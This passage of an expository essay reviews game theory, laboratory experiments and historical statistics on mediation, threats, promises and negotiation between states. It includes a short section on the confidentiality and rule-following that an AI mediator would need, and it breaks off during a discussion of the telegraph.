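The sessions with fewer strong players show this without any secrecy about strength. The best rule there is harsher. The computer always quits after two claims of strength and quits a quarter of the time after one. This deters weak players from lying, which is more tempting in these sessions because a liar is more likely to meet another weak player and get 70 points. An honest strong player either gets an offer of 70, and can infer that the opponent reported weakness, or gets no offer. A strong player who pretended to be weak and refused every offer would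 earn just as much, since fighting a weak opponent also yields 70. Strong players were honest only about two thirds of the time. Casella and colleagues suggest that some may have preferred to decide for themselves whether to fight, rather than leave it to the computer.

They propose designing rules with some slack, so that people have a definite reason to be honest and to accept offers. When half of the sides are strong, for example, a mediator could give up secrecy and always offer 0.7 to a strong side that faces a weak one. This would lower the highest possible rate of peace from 87.5% to 80%. But an honest strong side would still gain by accepting an offer of half even if up to three quarters of weak sides lied, as long as other strong sides were honest and accepted too. Nobody has shown that this would work better with real players, and the harsher rule's poor results suggest that removing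 secrecy is not enough.

The human mediators did somewhat worse than the computer. They had no announced rule, no experience and no reputation to protect. When half of the players were strong, the human mediators quit in only 36% of the cases where both sides claimed to be strong, compared with 50% for the computer, even though they earned 40 points for quitting and only 20 for a proposal that a player refused. This fits the theory, in which a mediator's reluctance to walk away is a problem, but the human mediators differed from the computer in so many other ways that the experiment can't show how much that reluctance mattered.

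One experiment isn't enough to show that confidential mediation doesn't work. Casella and colleagues knew of only one other test of a theoretical mediation rule, by Blume and colleagues in 2019, in a game where just one side had a secret. In that test, the mediator made people more truthful and raised their earnings moderately. Governments also have more time and better advice than students in a 90-minute session. But the students had no reason to doubt that the computer would keep their secrets and follow its rule, while a government would have to worry about both.

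### When the secret is resolve

The result also depends on what the two sides are hiding. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, studied disputes where each side knows who would probably win a war but not how much the other would suffer. They found that a mediator whose only information comes from the two sides can't achieve anything that direct talk could not.

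To see why, suppose B in the territory example can talk to a mediator who will advise A. If the mediator's advice could persuade A to ask for 65 instead of 85, a soft B will say whatever produces that advice. If the advice never changes A's demand, a soft B has no reason to lie, but its honesty has no effect. This remains true if the mediator favours one side or even wants a war.

To prove it in general, Fey and Ramsay showed how two states could replace any mediator with public announcements. A mediator hears both sides' reports and then makes a proposal, perhaps chosen partly at random. The two sides can do this themselves if each announces its cost of war and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two random numbers and drop anything before the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 make 0.3. Neither side can influence the result as long as the other picks its number at random. They use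 the result to draw the proposal that the mediator would have made. If either side departs from that proposal, both reject the deal and go to war.

This works because A's prospects in a war depend on its own costs and its chance of winning. Learning that B would suffer badly doesn't make A any more willing to fight, so B can safely announce its costs. But announcing that its army is weak would raise what A expects to gain by attacking. Hörner and colleagues explain the difference between the two results in the same way. Secrecy can therefore help when the rivals are unsure who would win, but not when they are unsure how much the other would suffer.

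A mediator can still help in disputes about resolve if it knows something that the two sides don't. During a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1990, the American envoy Robert Gates shared US intelligence and the results of war games with both governments, and told them that neither would benefit from a war. But the two sides have to believe the mediator, and one that simply wants peace has a reason to exaggerate each side's resolve to the other.

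Fey and Ramsay looked for support in records of 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984. Mediators who only passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. If governments call in mediators mainly for the hardest disputes, though, this comparison would understate the benefit. Fey and Ramsay also cite the political scientist Burcu Savun, who estimated that mediators with good information of their own had a 40% chance of success, compared with 1.4% for those without any. But Savun measured information by a mediator's embassies, trade and alliances with the two sides, which also give a mediator influence, so some of the difference may come from pressure rather than knowledge.

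Their third piece of evidence is mixed. Wilkenfeld and colleagues had 212 students at the University of Maryland play the leaders of Ecuador and Peru in a border crisis. Some pairs had no mediator, some had one who could only carry messages and discuss ideas, and some had one who could also offer aid or threaten sanctions. Only the mediators with aid and sanctions made the crises shorter and the outcomes better for the players. But both kinds of mediator made an agreement more likely, which is more than Fey and Ramsay's theory would lead us to expect from a mediator who only carries messages.

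### Arming before the talks begin

The analysis so far takes the strength of the two sides as given, but governments choose how much to arm, and what they expect from future talks may influence that choice. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) found that direct talks can cause more wars even if they make each dispute less dangerous.

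Suppose the prize and the costs of war stay the same, but each side secretly decides whether to pay 0.125 to become strong. Without talks, strong sides demand 0.7 of the prize and weak sides demand 0.3. Two weak sides split the remainder equally, so each gets half the prize, while two strong sides go to war. If half of all sides arm, a strong side gets 0.525 on average and a weak one 0.4. The difference equals the cost of arming, so neither side would gain by changing its decision. War breaks out in a quarter of disputes.

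Now suppose that direct talks allow one in ten strong pairs to settle on an equal split. If no more sides armed, the risk of war would fall from 25% to 22.5%. But arming becomes slightly more attractive, because a strong side is less likely to fight another one. More sides therefore arm, until a strong side again has a 50% chance of war. This happens when 55.6% of sides are strong, and war then breaks out in 27.8% of disputes.

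The confidential mediator has the opposite effect. If half of all sides were strong, a weak side would get 0.4375 with the mediator's help, while a strong side would still get 0.525. The advantage of being strong would be only 0.0875, which is less than the cost of arming. Arming therefore falls until about 44% of sides are strong, at which point the risk of war is about 16%. This works even if the mediator cares only about settling the current dispute. To settle it, the mediator makes posing as strong less rewarding, which also makes becoming strong less rewarding.

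Meirowitz and colleagues proved that direct talks backfire in this way when arming is neither too cheap nor too expensive. That range of costs can be narrow, and with the numbers used here it runs only from about 0.114 to 0.14. The talks also have to be informative enough to prevent some wars between strong sides, since talks that everybody ignores would not change anyone's reasons for arming.

The evidence from actual conflicts is thin. In a working version with the same title, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2013) compared government armies in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2003. The armies averaged about 274,000 troops where there were only direct negotiations and about 124,000 where there was a mediator. The theory would predict this difference, but large and powerful governments may just be less willing to accept a mediator.

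Other kinds of outside help can encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent. In *Third-Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2022) found that the most natural ways of intervening to protect people from war create incentives that largely defeat the purpose. The mediator that discourages arming relies on the same secrecy that worked badly in the laboratory, so Casella and colleagues advise caution about the arming result.

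### What an AI mediator would have to supply

The computer mediator in the experiment was a short program that included a lottery, so the theory does not require artificial intelligence. An AI system could help with parts of mediation the experiment left out, such as reading long submissions in two languages or turning a dispute over several issues into proposals. But the two governments would gain from secrecy only if they trusted the system in three respects.

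**Confidentiality** would have to be nearly perfect. In the example, a weak side does equally well by lying and by telling the truth, so even a small chance of a leak makes lying the better choice. Suppose a strong opponent has a 10% chance of seeing the weak side's report before answering an offer of half. If it sees the report, it will refuse the offer and attack. With that risk, an honest report of weakness is worth about 0.428 to the weak side, while a false claim of strength is still worth 0.4375. A government would be unwise to admit a weakness to the system if it thinks the other side's intelligence service might have access to the system or to the company running it.

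A language model is hard to use as a mediator with a known rule. Players in the experiment could read the computer's exact probabilities on a screen. A language model's proposals can change with the wording of a report or an update to the model, so neither government could calculate in advance what it would get for answering honestly. The two governments could avoid this problem by having the AI system handle the conversation and a simple program, which both have inspected, make the proposal. Checking afterwards that the program had followed its rule would still be difficult, because a full record would show each side what the other had reported.

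**A credible readiness to quit** may be the hardest to arrange, and easy communication makes it harder. A human mediator who walks out has a reputation to protect and may not come back. An AI mediator can easily start again a minute later, and both governments would have a reason to ask it to, since two strong sides would rather divide what is in dispute than fight. In their 2013 version, Meirowitz and colleagues had to assume that two sides who reject the mediator's proposal can't then make their own deal. If the leaders can talk by hotline or any other channel as soon as the mediator quits, a weak side that has lied about its strength has much less to fear.

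## Laboratory experiments on threats and promises

In theory, when leaders talk directly, threats and promises that are easy to make should have little effect if one side gains by deceiving the other. Experimenters have tested this by giving people something to fight over and letting only some of them talk. Talk often makes a difference even when theory predicts it won't, though it can also fail in cases where it should help.

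The best-known failure comes from the trucking game of Deutsch and Krauss (1962), in *Studies of interpersonal bargaining*. According to PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023), the players were clerical workers at the Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two players drive trucks in opposite directions, and each earns more by arriving sooner. The short route has a stretch with room for only one truck, and the detour is long enough to lose money, so it makes sense to take turns on the short route. In some versions, one or both players control a gate that can block the other's truck.

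In the original experiment of 1960, pairs without gates made a combined profit of about $2 over 20 trips. Pairs with one gate lost about $4, and pairs with two gates lost almost $9. According to *The Face of Bargaining*, when later versions added a way to talk, players who were free to talk did no better than players who couldn't. Requiring them to talk helped only when one player had a gate, not when both did.

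Neither player in this game has a secret about strength or resolve, and both lose money while their trucks are stuck, so a chance to agree on taking turns should have been valuable to them. *The Face of Bargaining* discusses the results in terms of saving face, since a player who yields to a gate may feel humiliated even when yielding would earn more money. Krauss later returned to the subject with Morsella in *Communication and Conflict*, which questions the common belief that talking is always the right response to a conflict.

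### Promises, spoken and written

Talk has worked much better in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. A 2010 meta-analysis by the psychologist Daniel Balliet, which pooled the results of many experiments, estimated that communication increased cooperation by about one standard deviation on average, a large effect. The effect was stronger for face-to-face discussion than for written messages.

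An earlier meta-analysis by David Sally, from 1995, found a similar difference. *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2009) summarises his results: players cooperated more when they could speak before a larger share of the rounds and when the experimenters asked them for promises, but written communication had no significant link to cooperation. The form of the writing also matters, since in another experiment the paper describes, people contributed more to a common fund when they could write freely in a chat room than when they could send only numbers, and most when they met face to face.

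In Bracht and Feltovich's own experiment, a written promise alone did little to increase cooperation. An investor can keep 2 points or hand them to a partner. If the investor hands them over, they grow to 8, and the partner either splits them equally or keeps them all. The experiment had 240 participants, mostly students in London and Exeter. In some sessions, the partner could first send the message "Split" or "Keep", which had little effect on what either player did. In others, the investor saw what the partner had done the last time somebody invested, and this raised cooperation substantially. The effect disappeared in the last round, when partners knew that no later investor would see their decision.

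Sending the message "Split" falsely carries no penalty by itself. A visible record gives the partner something to lose by keeping the money, so it works like the penalty for lying in the bargaining models. Technology has made short written messages the easiest kind to send, but these experiments give the least reason to expect much from them.

Many people keep promises that nobody can enforce. One explanation is guilt: a promise raises the other person's expectations, and the person who made it dislikes disappointing them. Another is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expected. *Promises and Punishment* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) suggests a third explanation, that people have a selfish reason to keep a promise if they foresee that breaking it would make the other person angry enough to punish them. In the experiment, 200 people played a game in which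 one player could invest money, the other could share the proceeds or take most of them, and the investor could then destroy everything. In half of the rounds, the other player could send a message of up to 140 characters before the investor decided whether to invest. Promises made investors expect better treatment, and investors punished more often when the other player broke a promise.

*Communication and Conflict Management* (2015) uses a repeated game that is closer to a contest over territory than social dilemmas are. Players spend money to win a prize from each other. Most stopped spending on conflict once they could talk, and they continued to hold back after communication ended. Adding a third party who could punish them brought no further improvement. Talk helped less when the players couldn't divide the prize, which suggests that indivisible prizes may be a more serious problem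 for ordinary people than for the fully rational leaders in Fearon's argument.

The results are mixed when bargainers have private information. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, in *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining*, studied buyers and sellers who each knew only their own valuation of an item, and reported that communication helps people do better than economic theory predicts. But in a 1991 experiment where only one side knew how much there was to divide, people behaved much the same whether or not they could talk. In a 2003 experiment, liars did better in the short run, but the people they had lied to punished them later.

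### Threatening a stranger

Threats are a harder test than promises, because the sender and the listener usually want opposite things. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) review the last two experiments and then design a game in which a free threat should have no effect. The game resembles the position of a government facing several regions that might each try to break away.

A defender meets eight entrants one after another. Each entrant decides whether to challenge, and the defender decides whether to fight a challenge. One defender in three is strong and always prefers to fight. A weak defender earns 160 points by giving way and 70 by fighting. Entrants don't know which kind they face, but they can see how the defender answered earlier challenges. A weak defender has a good reason to fight at first, because giving way once would show every later entrant that it is weak.

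Sixteen students played entrants and 16 played defenders. They played the whole sequence five times without communicating. Then they played again, but before each entrant decided, the defender had to say whether it would fight. Only that entrant saw the message, so bluffing did not harm the defender's reputation.

Defenders threatened to fight 91% of the time. Only 38% of the first entrants challenged after a threat, compared with 83% without one. The threats contained too little information to justify such a change. If all the strong defenders were among the 91% who threatened, a threat should have raised an entrant's estimate of the chance that the defender was strong only from 33% to about 37%.

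Threats also deterred the second entrant if the first had stayed out. In that case, 52% of second entrants challenged after a threat, compared with all of them when there was no threat. From the third entrant on, threats no longer deterred, and towards the end they made a challenge slightly more likely. By then, entrants could judge defenders by their past actions.

The threats also changed the defenders' behaviour. When they were weak, the same people chose to fight the first entrant an average of 16 percentage points more often than they had in silence, though with 16 defenders this could be chance (p = 0.06). Among defenders who had already given way once, 17% chose to fight when they could send messages, compared with less than 3% in silence. They had nothing to gain by carrying out a threat, since later entrants would never learn that it had been made.

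Tingley and Walter think the main reason is that some players didn't fully understand the game. According to the standard theory, the first entrants should never challenge, because even a weak defender will fight at that stage. In the games without talk, entrants challenged far too often and weak defenders gave way too often. A threat may have shown the entrant that this defender knew how to play. If so, talk moved people towards the behaviour that the theory predicts for players who can't talk. Tingley and Walter also allow for simpler motives, such as a dislike of lying or a wish to be consistent.

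The experiment was small, and the rounds with messages always came after the silent ones, so practice could explain part of the change. But Tingley and Walter found little sign of learning during the silent rounds, and a drop from 83% to 38% seems too large and sudden to come from practice alone.

### Anger at an ignored threat

*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 294 participants at Virginia Tech, on what happens when somebody ignores a threat. In one version of the game, the first player can share, which leaves her $7 and the other player $13, or grab, which gives her $17 and leaves $3. After a grab, the second player can accept the $3 or punish, which leaves both with nothing. Punishing costs the second player $3 and gains nothing, so a player who cares only about money would never do it, and the first player should ignore any threat to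 do so.

In half of the sessions, the second player could write a message of up to 140 characters. Players met a new partner each round, and the cost of punishing varied from $1 to $5. Half of the rounds used a longer game, in which the first player had to grab twice and any message came between the two grabs.

First players shared in 58% of the games with messages and 41% of those without. Just over half of the messages contained a threat. In the shorter game, first players shared after 66% of threats and 46% of other messages. When they grabbed anyway, second players punished them 43% of the time after a threat and 18% after another message. If that 43% applied to the version above, grabbing would still have earned 0.57 × $17 = $9.69 on average, compared with $7 for sharing, so many people gave way to threats they could have profitably ignored.

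Dufwenberg and colleagues explain this with a model of anger. Frustration is the gap between what a person expected to get and the best they can still get, and a frustrated person will pay to hurt the other player. A second player who always expected to end up with $3 feels no frustration after a grab and accepts. One who expected $13 has a gap of 10. In the model, accepting is then worth

3 − θ × 10 × 17,

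where θ measures how strongly the person reacts to frustration and 17 is what the other player would get away with. Punishing is worth 0, so the second player punishes if θ is more than 3/170, or about 0.018.

In this model, sending a threat can make it credible. A second player who sends one expects the first player to share, so he will be angrier if she grabs and more likely to carry out the threat. The first player can foresee this, which gives her a reason to share. The players' estimates support part of this account. In the shorter game, first players on average put the chance of punishment at 41% without messages and 60% with them, and second players put the chance of sharing at 31% without messages and 45% with them. Threats produced these increases, while other messages did little to raise either estimate.

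It is less clear that sending a threat makes people more willing to punish. The experimenters decided who could send messages, but players chose whether to threaten. Those who sent more threats also said they were more willing to punish unfair offers, so they might have punished more often anyway. Second players punished 30% of grabs both with and without messages, but Dufwenberg and colleagues warn that this comparison is also misleading, because threats had already deterred some of the grabs. The players' stated plans avoid that problem and suggest a modest effect. In the shorter game, second players put their own chance of punishing a grab at 38% without messages and 45% with them.

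The outcome most relevant to conflict, in which both players ended up with nothing, occurred in about 18% of games without messages and 13% of games with them, so the threats prevented more fights than they caused. Players who could threaten earned more, while players who received the messages earned less. Each pair's combined earnings rose by about $1.

Other experiments suggest that people don't always carry out their threats. *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019) describes a 2004 experiment in which people tended to keep their promises but not their threats. However, players had occasion to carry out only five threats, and they carried out one. In a 2013 group experiment, threats raised contributions to a common fund, but the effect weakened as the game went on.

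### A peacemaker and a provocateur

Baliga and Sjöström, whose model of arms races appeared above, later worked out how an outsider could start a conflict with words alone. Suppose a provocateur wants state 1 to attack and knows how reluctant state 1 is to do so. If state 1 has already made up its mind, provocation is pointless. If state 1 is undecided, a public provocation can frighten state 2 into a hostile stance, and state 1 then turns hostile in response. State 2 can therefore infer from a provocation that state 1 is undecided. A peacemaker, however, calls for peace whatever it knows, so both states should ignore it.

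Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, tested this with 200 people at a university in Mexico City. Two players each choose to be hawkish or dovish. A dove gets 95 points against another dove and 10 against a hawk. A hawk gets 105 against a dove and 95 against another hawk, minus, in either case, a private cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 95. Players whose cost lies between 10 and 85, almost 80% of them, want to do whatever the other does. In some groups, a third player who knew the first player's cost sent both of them a public message, "hawkish" or "dovish". Everyone knew whether this third player was a peacemaker or a provocateur.

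The table gives the share of players who chose to be hawkish. The last two columns allow for differences in the players' costs.

| | All rounds | After a dovish message | After a hawkish message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No third player | 36.4% | | |
| Peacemaker | 18.5% | 15.0% | 57.3% |
| Provocateur | 33.8% | 23.2% | 46.1% |

The theory predicts that the provocateur's messages will increase the rate of hawkish choices and that the peacemaker's will have no effect. In the experiment, the peacemaker's messages halved that rate, and the provocateur's made no significant difference.

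The provocateurs knew the first player's cost but didn't use that knowledge. In theory they should have sent a hawkish message about 11% of the time, when the first player was undecided. Instead they sent one about half the time, whatever the cost. Hawkish messages made players more hawkish and dovish messages made them less so, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A provocateur who sent only hawkish messages might have increased conflict considerably, unless the players had learned to ignore them.

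Evdokimov and Garfagnini explain the players' responses with Schelling's idea of a focal point. When people want to match each other and could do so in more than one way, anything that draws attention to one option can lead them to choose it. This works even if the focal point contains no information, because each player expects the other to notice it too. For example, a driver who meets another car on a narrow road will follow a bystander's wave without asking what the bystander knows. This also explains why a dovish message worked about as well from a provocateur as from a peacemaker.

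A focal point can help only people who want to match each other, so it would do much less in a dispute over dividing a territory, where each side wants the other to give way. The peacemaker's influence may also fade as players gain experience. Among people who had already played 12 paid rounds without a third player, 29% were hawkish after a peacemaker's dovish message and 30% after a hawkish one, though peacemakers sent so few hawkish messages that this comparison is imprecise. Experienced players still responded to provocateurs, and were hawkish 37% of the time after a dovish message and 49% after a hawkish one.

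### From students to governments

Most of these players were students who went home with less than $25, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to how governments behave. Stakes mattered even within the laboratory. In the shorter game of *Credible Threats*, without messages, second players punished 65% of grabs when it cost them $1 and only 8% when it cost them $5. If a few dollars can deter most angry players from punishing, anger seems a weak reason to believe a threat of war. But a leader who goes to war in anger personally bears only a small part of the losses, while the students paid the full cost of punishing.

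Experience may matter more than the stakes. If threats work by showing that the sender understands the game, they should have less effect between governments with skilled diplomats. Tingley and Walter doubt this because they suspect that leaders differ in ability about as much as the students in their experiment did. They suggest running such experiments with military officers and diplomats, which would test this directly. Students' mistakes also affected the computer-mediator experiment, but there they made talking less useful than predicted.

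The players were also anonymous strangers, whereas rival governments usually know a lot about each other's past conduct. Free threats stopped working after two rounds in Tingley and Walter's game, and a single past decision influenced players more than a promise did in Bracht and Feltovich's. Two states with decades of crises behind them are more like players in the eighth round than in the first. If the laboratory results apply to states at all, free talk should matter most when the states have little history to go by, for example when a new leader takes office or when they first face each other over a new kind of weapon.

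## Statistics on diplomacy, communication technology and war

Historical records avoid the main weakness of laboratory experiments because they cover ministers and generals who risked losing a real war. But governments were not randomly assigned to talk. They talk most urgently when war is close, so simple comparisons between governments that talked and those that didn't are misleading.

Comparing crises with and without talks can be misleading if states hold talks mainly in the most dangerous crises. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 grave crises each carry a 40% risk of war, which talks cut to 20%, and that another 100 mild crises each carry a 10% risk without talks. If states hold talks in all the grave crises and none of the mild ones, 20 of the grave crises end in war, compared with 10 of the mild ones. Someone who compared the two groups would conclude that talks double the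 risk of war, when they actually halved it in the grave crises and prevented 20 wars.

The usual remedy is to compare crises of similar gravity, but researchers have to judge gravity from outside. Suppose all 100 grave crises had talks, none of the 100 mild ones did, and researchers misjudge one in five of each. Of the 100 they rate as grave, 80 had talks and 16 of those led to war (20%), while 20 had no talks and 2 of those led to war (10%). The percentages are the same among the crises they rate as mild, so talks still seem to double the risk of war. Perfect ratings wouldn't help either, because this example has no grave crises without talks to compare with the others. The researchers would need some grave crises that went without talks for an unrelated reason, such as a broken cable.

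Embassies create the opposite error. States tend to open them where relations are already good, so embassies would appear to prevent war even if they had no effect. And if talking settles a quarrel early, the quarrel may never appear in a list of crises.

### What diplomats learned from each other

One way to reduce these problems is to ask whether talking changed what governments believed before asking whether it prevented wars. It did in Trager's case from 1876, when a private German reply changed Russian expectations. In *How Perceptions of Intentions Form*, Trager (2017) used the Confidential Print to find out how often this happened. The Print was a collection of papers that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet, its own officials and the monarch, and from the 1850s it included nearly every important Foreign Office document.

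Trager recorded each conclusion that British officials drew between 1855 and July 1914 about the security plans of Austria-Hungary, France, Germany or Russia, and the reason they gave for it. Under the rules in *The Inference Dataset* (2017), an event that led to two conclusions counts as two observations, while a conclusion that officials repeated for the same reason counts once.

Trager (2016) reports in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* that about half of the conclusions came from diplomatic encounters and a much smaller share from military factors, such as new weapons or the balance of power. A second dataset covers the demands, offers and assurances that the other European powers made between 1900 and 1914. It supports Trager's prediction that threats from a weaker adversary are more informative because the adversary risks more by making them.

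In *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020), the four scholars who reviewed Trager's book praised the data but pointed out its limits. Anne Sartori noted that officials write partly to win arguments and impress their superiors, and may not know why they believe what they believe. Foreign Office staff also spend their days talking to diplomats, so they may give diplomacy more credit than a general would. Todd Hall added that the records can't show which messages officials ignored. He also doubted that the findings would apply to rivals who don't share the customs of Europe's old great powers.

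A larger limitation is that a message can be informative without making war less likely. In 1859, Austria and the kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia had troops facing each other, and they could have agreed to a compromise in which both pulled back. Austria privately insisted that Piedmont pull back first. The British ambassador correctly concluded that Austria would not accept the compromise, and the war began that spring. Trager also argues that Britain's first concessions to Germany in 1938 led German leaders to expect larger ones, and they then demanded more.

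Threats can also do damage that a study of one crisis would miss. During the Crimean War of 1853–56, Austria sent Russia ultimatums, and Russia gave way without Austria having to act on them, so a researcher would count these threats as successes. In *Long-Term Consequences of Aggressive Diplomacy*, Trager (2012) studied their later effects by comparing nearly identical foreign policy situations before and after the ultimatums. This removes much of the selection problem, because the countries and the issues stay almost the same. Trager recounts in his book *Diplomacy* (2017) that the threats turned Russia against Austria and led it to favour Prussia, which helped Prussia to create a German state. This is one case, though, and the war changed much else in Europe over the same years.

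*Public and Private Information in International Crises* uses a statistical model to sort French diplomatic cables from 1871 to 1914 by topic, then uses the topics to forecast when France would enter a militarized dispute (a threat, display or use of force between states). The forecasts were much better than those from models that relied on public information, such as the press and financial markets, so the diplomats were sending home information that investors and journalists didn't have. But better forecasts are not evidence that the cables prevented or caused any disputes.

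### Private words, public words and tanks

*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) compares the effects of different kinds of message during the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened the Western position in the city and American officials had to judge whether it would fight. Katagiri and Min collected more than 18,000 documents: State Department records of private conversations, translations of public statements, and White House papers. They classified about 1,900 passages by hand according to whether they expressed Soviet resolve, and trained a computer model to classify the rest.

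They then counted how many White House documents described the Soviets as resolved each week, and checked whether the number rose when the Soviets said or did something threatening. The average was about 2.5 documents a week. The estimates below are for one additional signal and include its effect in later weeks.

| Soviet signal | Increase in White House documents that perceived resolve |
|---|---|
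| Hostile action | 12–16% |
| Private statement by a senior official | 5–8% |
| Public statement by a senior official | Too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero |

Private statements therefore mattered more than public ones, the reverse of what the theory of tying hands suggests. Katagiri and Min attribute this to noise in the public statements. American monitors recorded over 10,700 public items about Berlin from the Soviet side, many aimed at audiences other than Washington. A private conversation was easier to interpret because it had only one audience.

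Even the private statements had small effects. It took roughly five to seven of them to produce one additional White House document. Senior officials had many other concerns, and they explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin in only 13 of the 172 US National Security Council meetings held between 1958 and November 1963.

If private Soviet threats increased in the same weeks as White House worry, Katagiri and Min assume that the threats contributed to the worry. They allow for hostile actions reported in the *New York Times*, but an event that the newspaper missed could have prompted both the threats and the worry. They also measure how often officials wrote about Soviet resolve, which is not quite the same as how strongly those officials believed in it.

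If the explanation is correct, though, cheaper communication has a drawback unrelated to lying. When sending a message costs almost nothing, governments send more of them, and each gets less attention from the same few people. Expensive public signals can also be misread. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert to show resolve, but according to Katagiri and Min, many Soviet leaders thought that President Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

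### Embassies, ambassadors and mediators

In 1817, governments had fewer than 200 diplomatic missions abroad. Today they have more than 8,000, according to Trager's review. This growth spanned both world wars and the long period since 1945 without a war between great powers, so the trend alone can't show whether diplomacy reduces conflict. Comparing pairs of countries with and without embassies is little better as evidence, since withdrawing diplomats is often a response to a dispute that has already begun.

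*Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy* (Malis, 2021) found that changes of US ambassador raised the risk of a militarized dispute and reduced American exports. The State Department usually rotates ambassadors after about three years, regardless of how relations with the host country are going. Malis used this schedule to isolate changes that were not caused by a quarrel.

This is good evidence that an established ambassador can make a difference, but it comes from one powerful country, and most militarized disputes stop far short of war. It is also little help in judging the effect of transmission cost, because a new ambassador has the same telephones and cables as the old one. The newcomer is more likely to lack local knowledge, personal relationships or influence with the government at home, and a faster connection would not supply any of these.

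Mediation has become more common. Hörner and colleagues cite the International Crisis Behavior project, a database of crises since 1918, in which mediators took part in 30% of crises between 1918 and 2001 and 46% of those between 1990 and 2001. Less than a third of the mediators were single states. These figures measure how often governments accepted help, but not whether it worked. The effect of mediation is hard to judge because mediators may get the hardest crises or choose those where a deal is already close.

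Kyle Beardsley's *Agreement without Peace?* (2008) used the same project's records to compare the short- and long-term results of mediating crises. Mediation did well at reducing hostilities in the short run, but its long-run record was mixed. Beardsley argues that a mediator can create temporary reasons to stop fighting, for example by offering aid or threatening sanctions. When the mediator's attention moves elsewhere, the two sides may find that the deal no longer suits them. This is the commitment problem again, and it is most serious when mediators push hard. Beardsley could adjust for differences between crises that were recorded in the database, but not for everything that leads governments to call in a mediator.

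In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) estimated whether each kind of action in a crisis tended to shorten or lengthen the time the crisis had left. They did this instead of assuming in advance that a meeting calms a crisis and a mobilization inflames it. Their data cover 475 crises and combine events coded by people with events coded by a language model.

The detailed record of these crises supports neither of the two classic theories in its simple form. One holds that crises get worse because threats aren't clear or credible enough, and the other that threats provoke retaliation. The same move, such as sending troops to a border, led to calm in some crises and to more trouble in others. But leaders choose their moves to suit their circumstances, so even this record can't fully separate the effect of a meeting from the reasons for holding it. The length of a crisis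 is also an imperfect measure of its danger, because a short crisis can end in surrender and a long one in compromise.

### Talking in order to keep fighting

The best data on negotiation concern wars that have already started. For *Words of War* (2025), Eric Min, who co-wrote the Berlin study, recorded the days on which the two sides negotiated in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found 189 rounds of talks, and only about a quarter led directly to the end of the fighting.

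Negotiations began at very different stages of different wars. Russia and Japan sent delegates to New Hampshire in August 1905, when 95% of their war was over, and reached a settlement within weeks. In the Falklands War of 1982, the American secretary of state began mediating between Britain and Argentina three days after the invasion. Two rounds of talks took up more than half of the war and achieved nothing. During the talks, British reinforcements crossed the Atlantic, and they went on to win the war.

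Min argues that governments often use talks to pursue a war rather than to end it. A pause in the fighting gives them time to bring up troops and supplies, and negotiating can relieve pressure from allies or make the enemy look unreasonable. In October 2022, Ukraine refused a Russian call for talks and a ceasefire because it suspected Russia wanted time to conscript soldiers and prepare an offensive. *Words of War* reports that Russian sources later confirmed this suspicion.

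Offering to talk can be risky, which restrains such tactics. The enemy may take the offer as a sign of weakness and fight harder, so a government that makes one anyway probably has a good reason, such as that it is clearly losing the war. But if outsiders press both sides to negotiate, agreeing no longer looks weak, and refusing may do a government harm. Governments that have no intention of settling can then join the talks.

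To test this, Min compared wars before and after 1945, when the United Nations and other institutions made it much easier to press warring states to talk. The two sides were negotiating on 11% of war days before 1945 and on 28% afterwards. A statistical search for the date when the frequency of talks changed most also identified 1945.

Min then treated each war as moving from day to day between fighting without talks, fighting with talks, and peace. Min estimated how the balance of recent battles affects the chance of each move, allowing for the two sides' strength, nuclear weapons, existing diplomatic representation and other differences between wars. Before 1945, talks were more likely to start when one side had been clearly winning over the previous 60 days, and such talks were more likely to succeed. After 1945, a clear trend on the battlefield no longer predicted when talks would start,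 but it still predicted whether they would succeed. *Words of War* also finds that talks led by outsiders were much less likely to end a war than talks the two sides started themselves.

In their 1897 war, Turkey and Greece didn't negotiate until Turkey was plainly winning. In Cyprus in 1974, by contrast, outsiders kept talks going almost constantly, but the talks accomplished little until Turkey had made large gains on the ground.

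Selection remains a problem, because outsiders may lead talks mainly in wars that neither side wants to settle, which could explain their poor record. Comparing wars before and after 1945 also can't isolate the effect of diplomatic pressure, since that year also brought nuclear weapons, new laws of war and better communications. Min tried to address this by looking at who was fighting, and found that minor powers, which are easier to pressure, were far more likely to enter talks that failed. Most of the data also don't show whether negotiators were sincere. Min infers sincerity partly from whether the talks ended the war, but sincere negotiators can fail too.

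Still, the study gives strong reason to think that talks can sometimes do harm. Min concludes that heavy outside pressure combined with an undecided battlefield will most likely produce insincere talks, which may prolong the fighting. Offering talks had drawbacks that discouraged governments that only wanted to buy time. A technology that made it effortless to open negotiations, and awkward to refuse them, could also remove those drawbacks.

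### The telegraph

A sudden fall in the cost of sending messages might make a better test, since inventors and cable companies did not time it to suit a particular crisis. The electric telegraph is the most dramatic example. Before it, messages between London and Washington went by ship.

The delays could be deadly, as in the War of 1812. In June 1812, Britain announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions that had angered the United States most. Two days later, the United States declared war, unaware of the announcement. British and American troops also fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their diplomats had signed a peace treaty in Belgium. A telegraph cable would very probably have prevented that battle. Whether it would have prevented the war is less certain, because the Americans fought on after learning that Britain had suspended the restrictions.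 They still objected to the British practice of seizing sailors from American ships.

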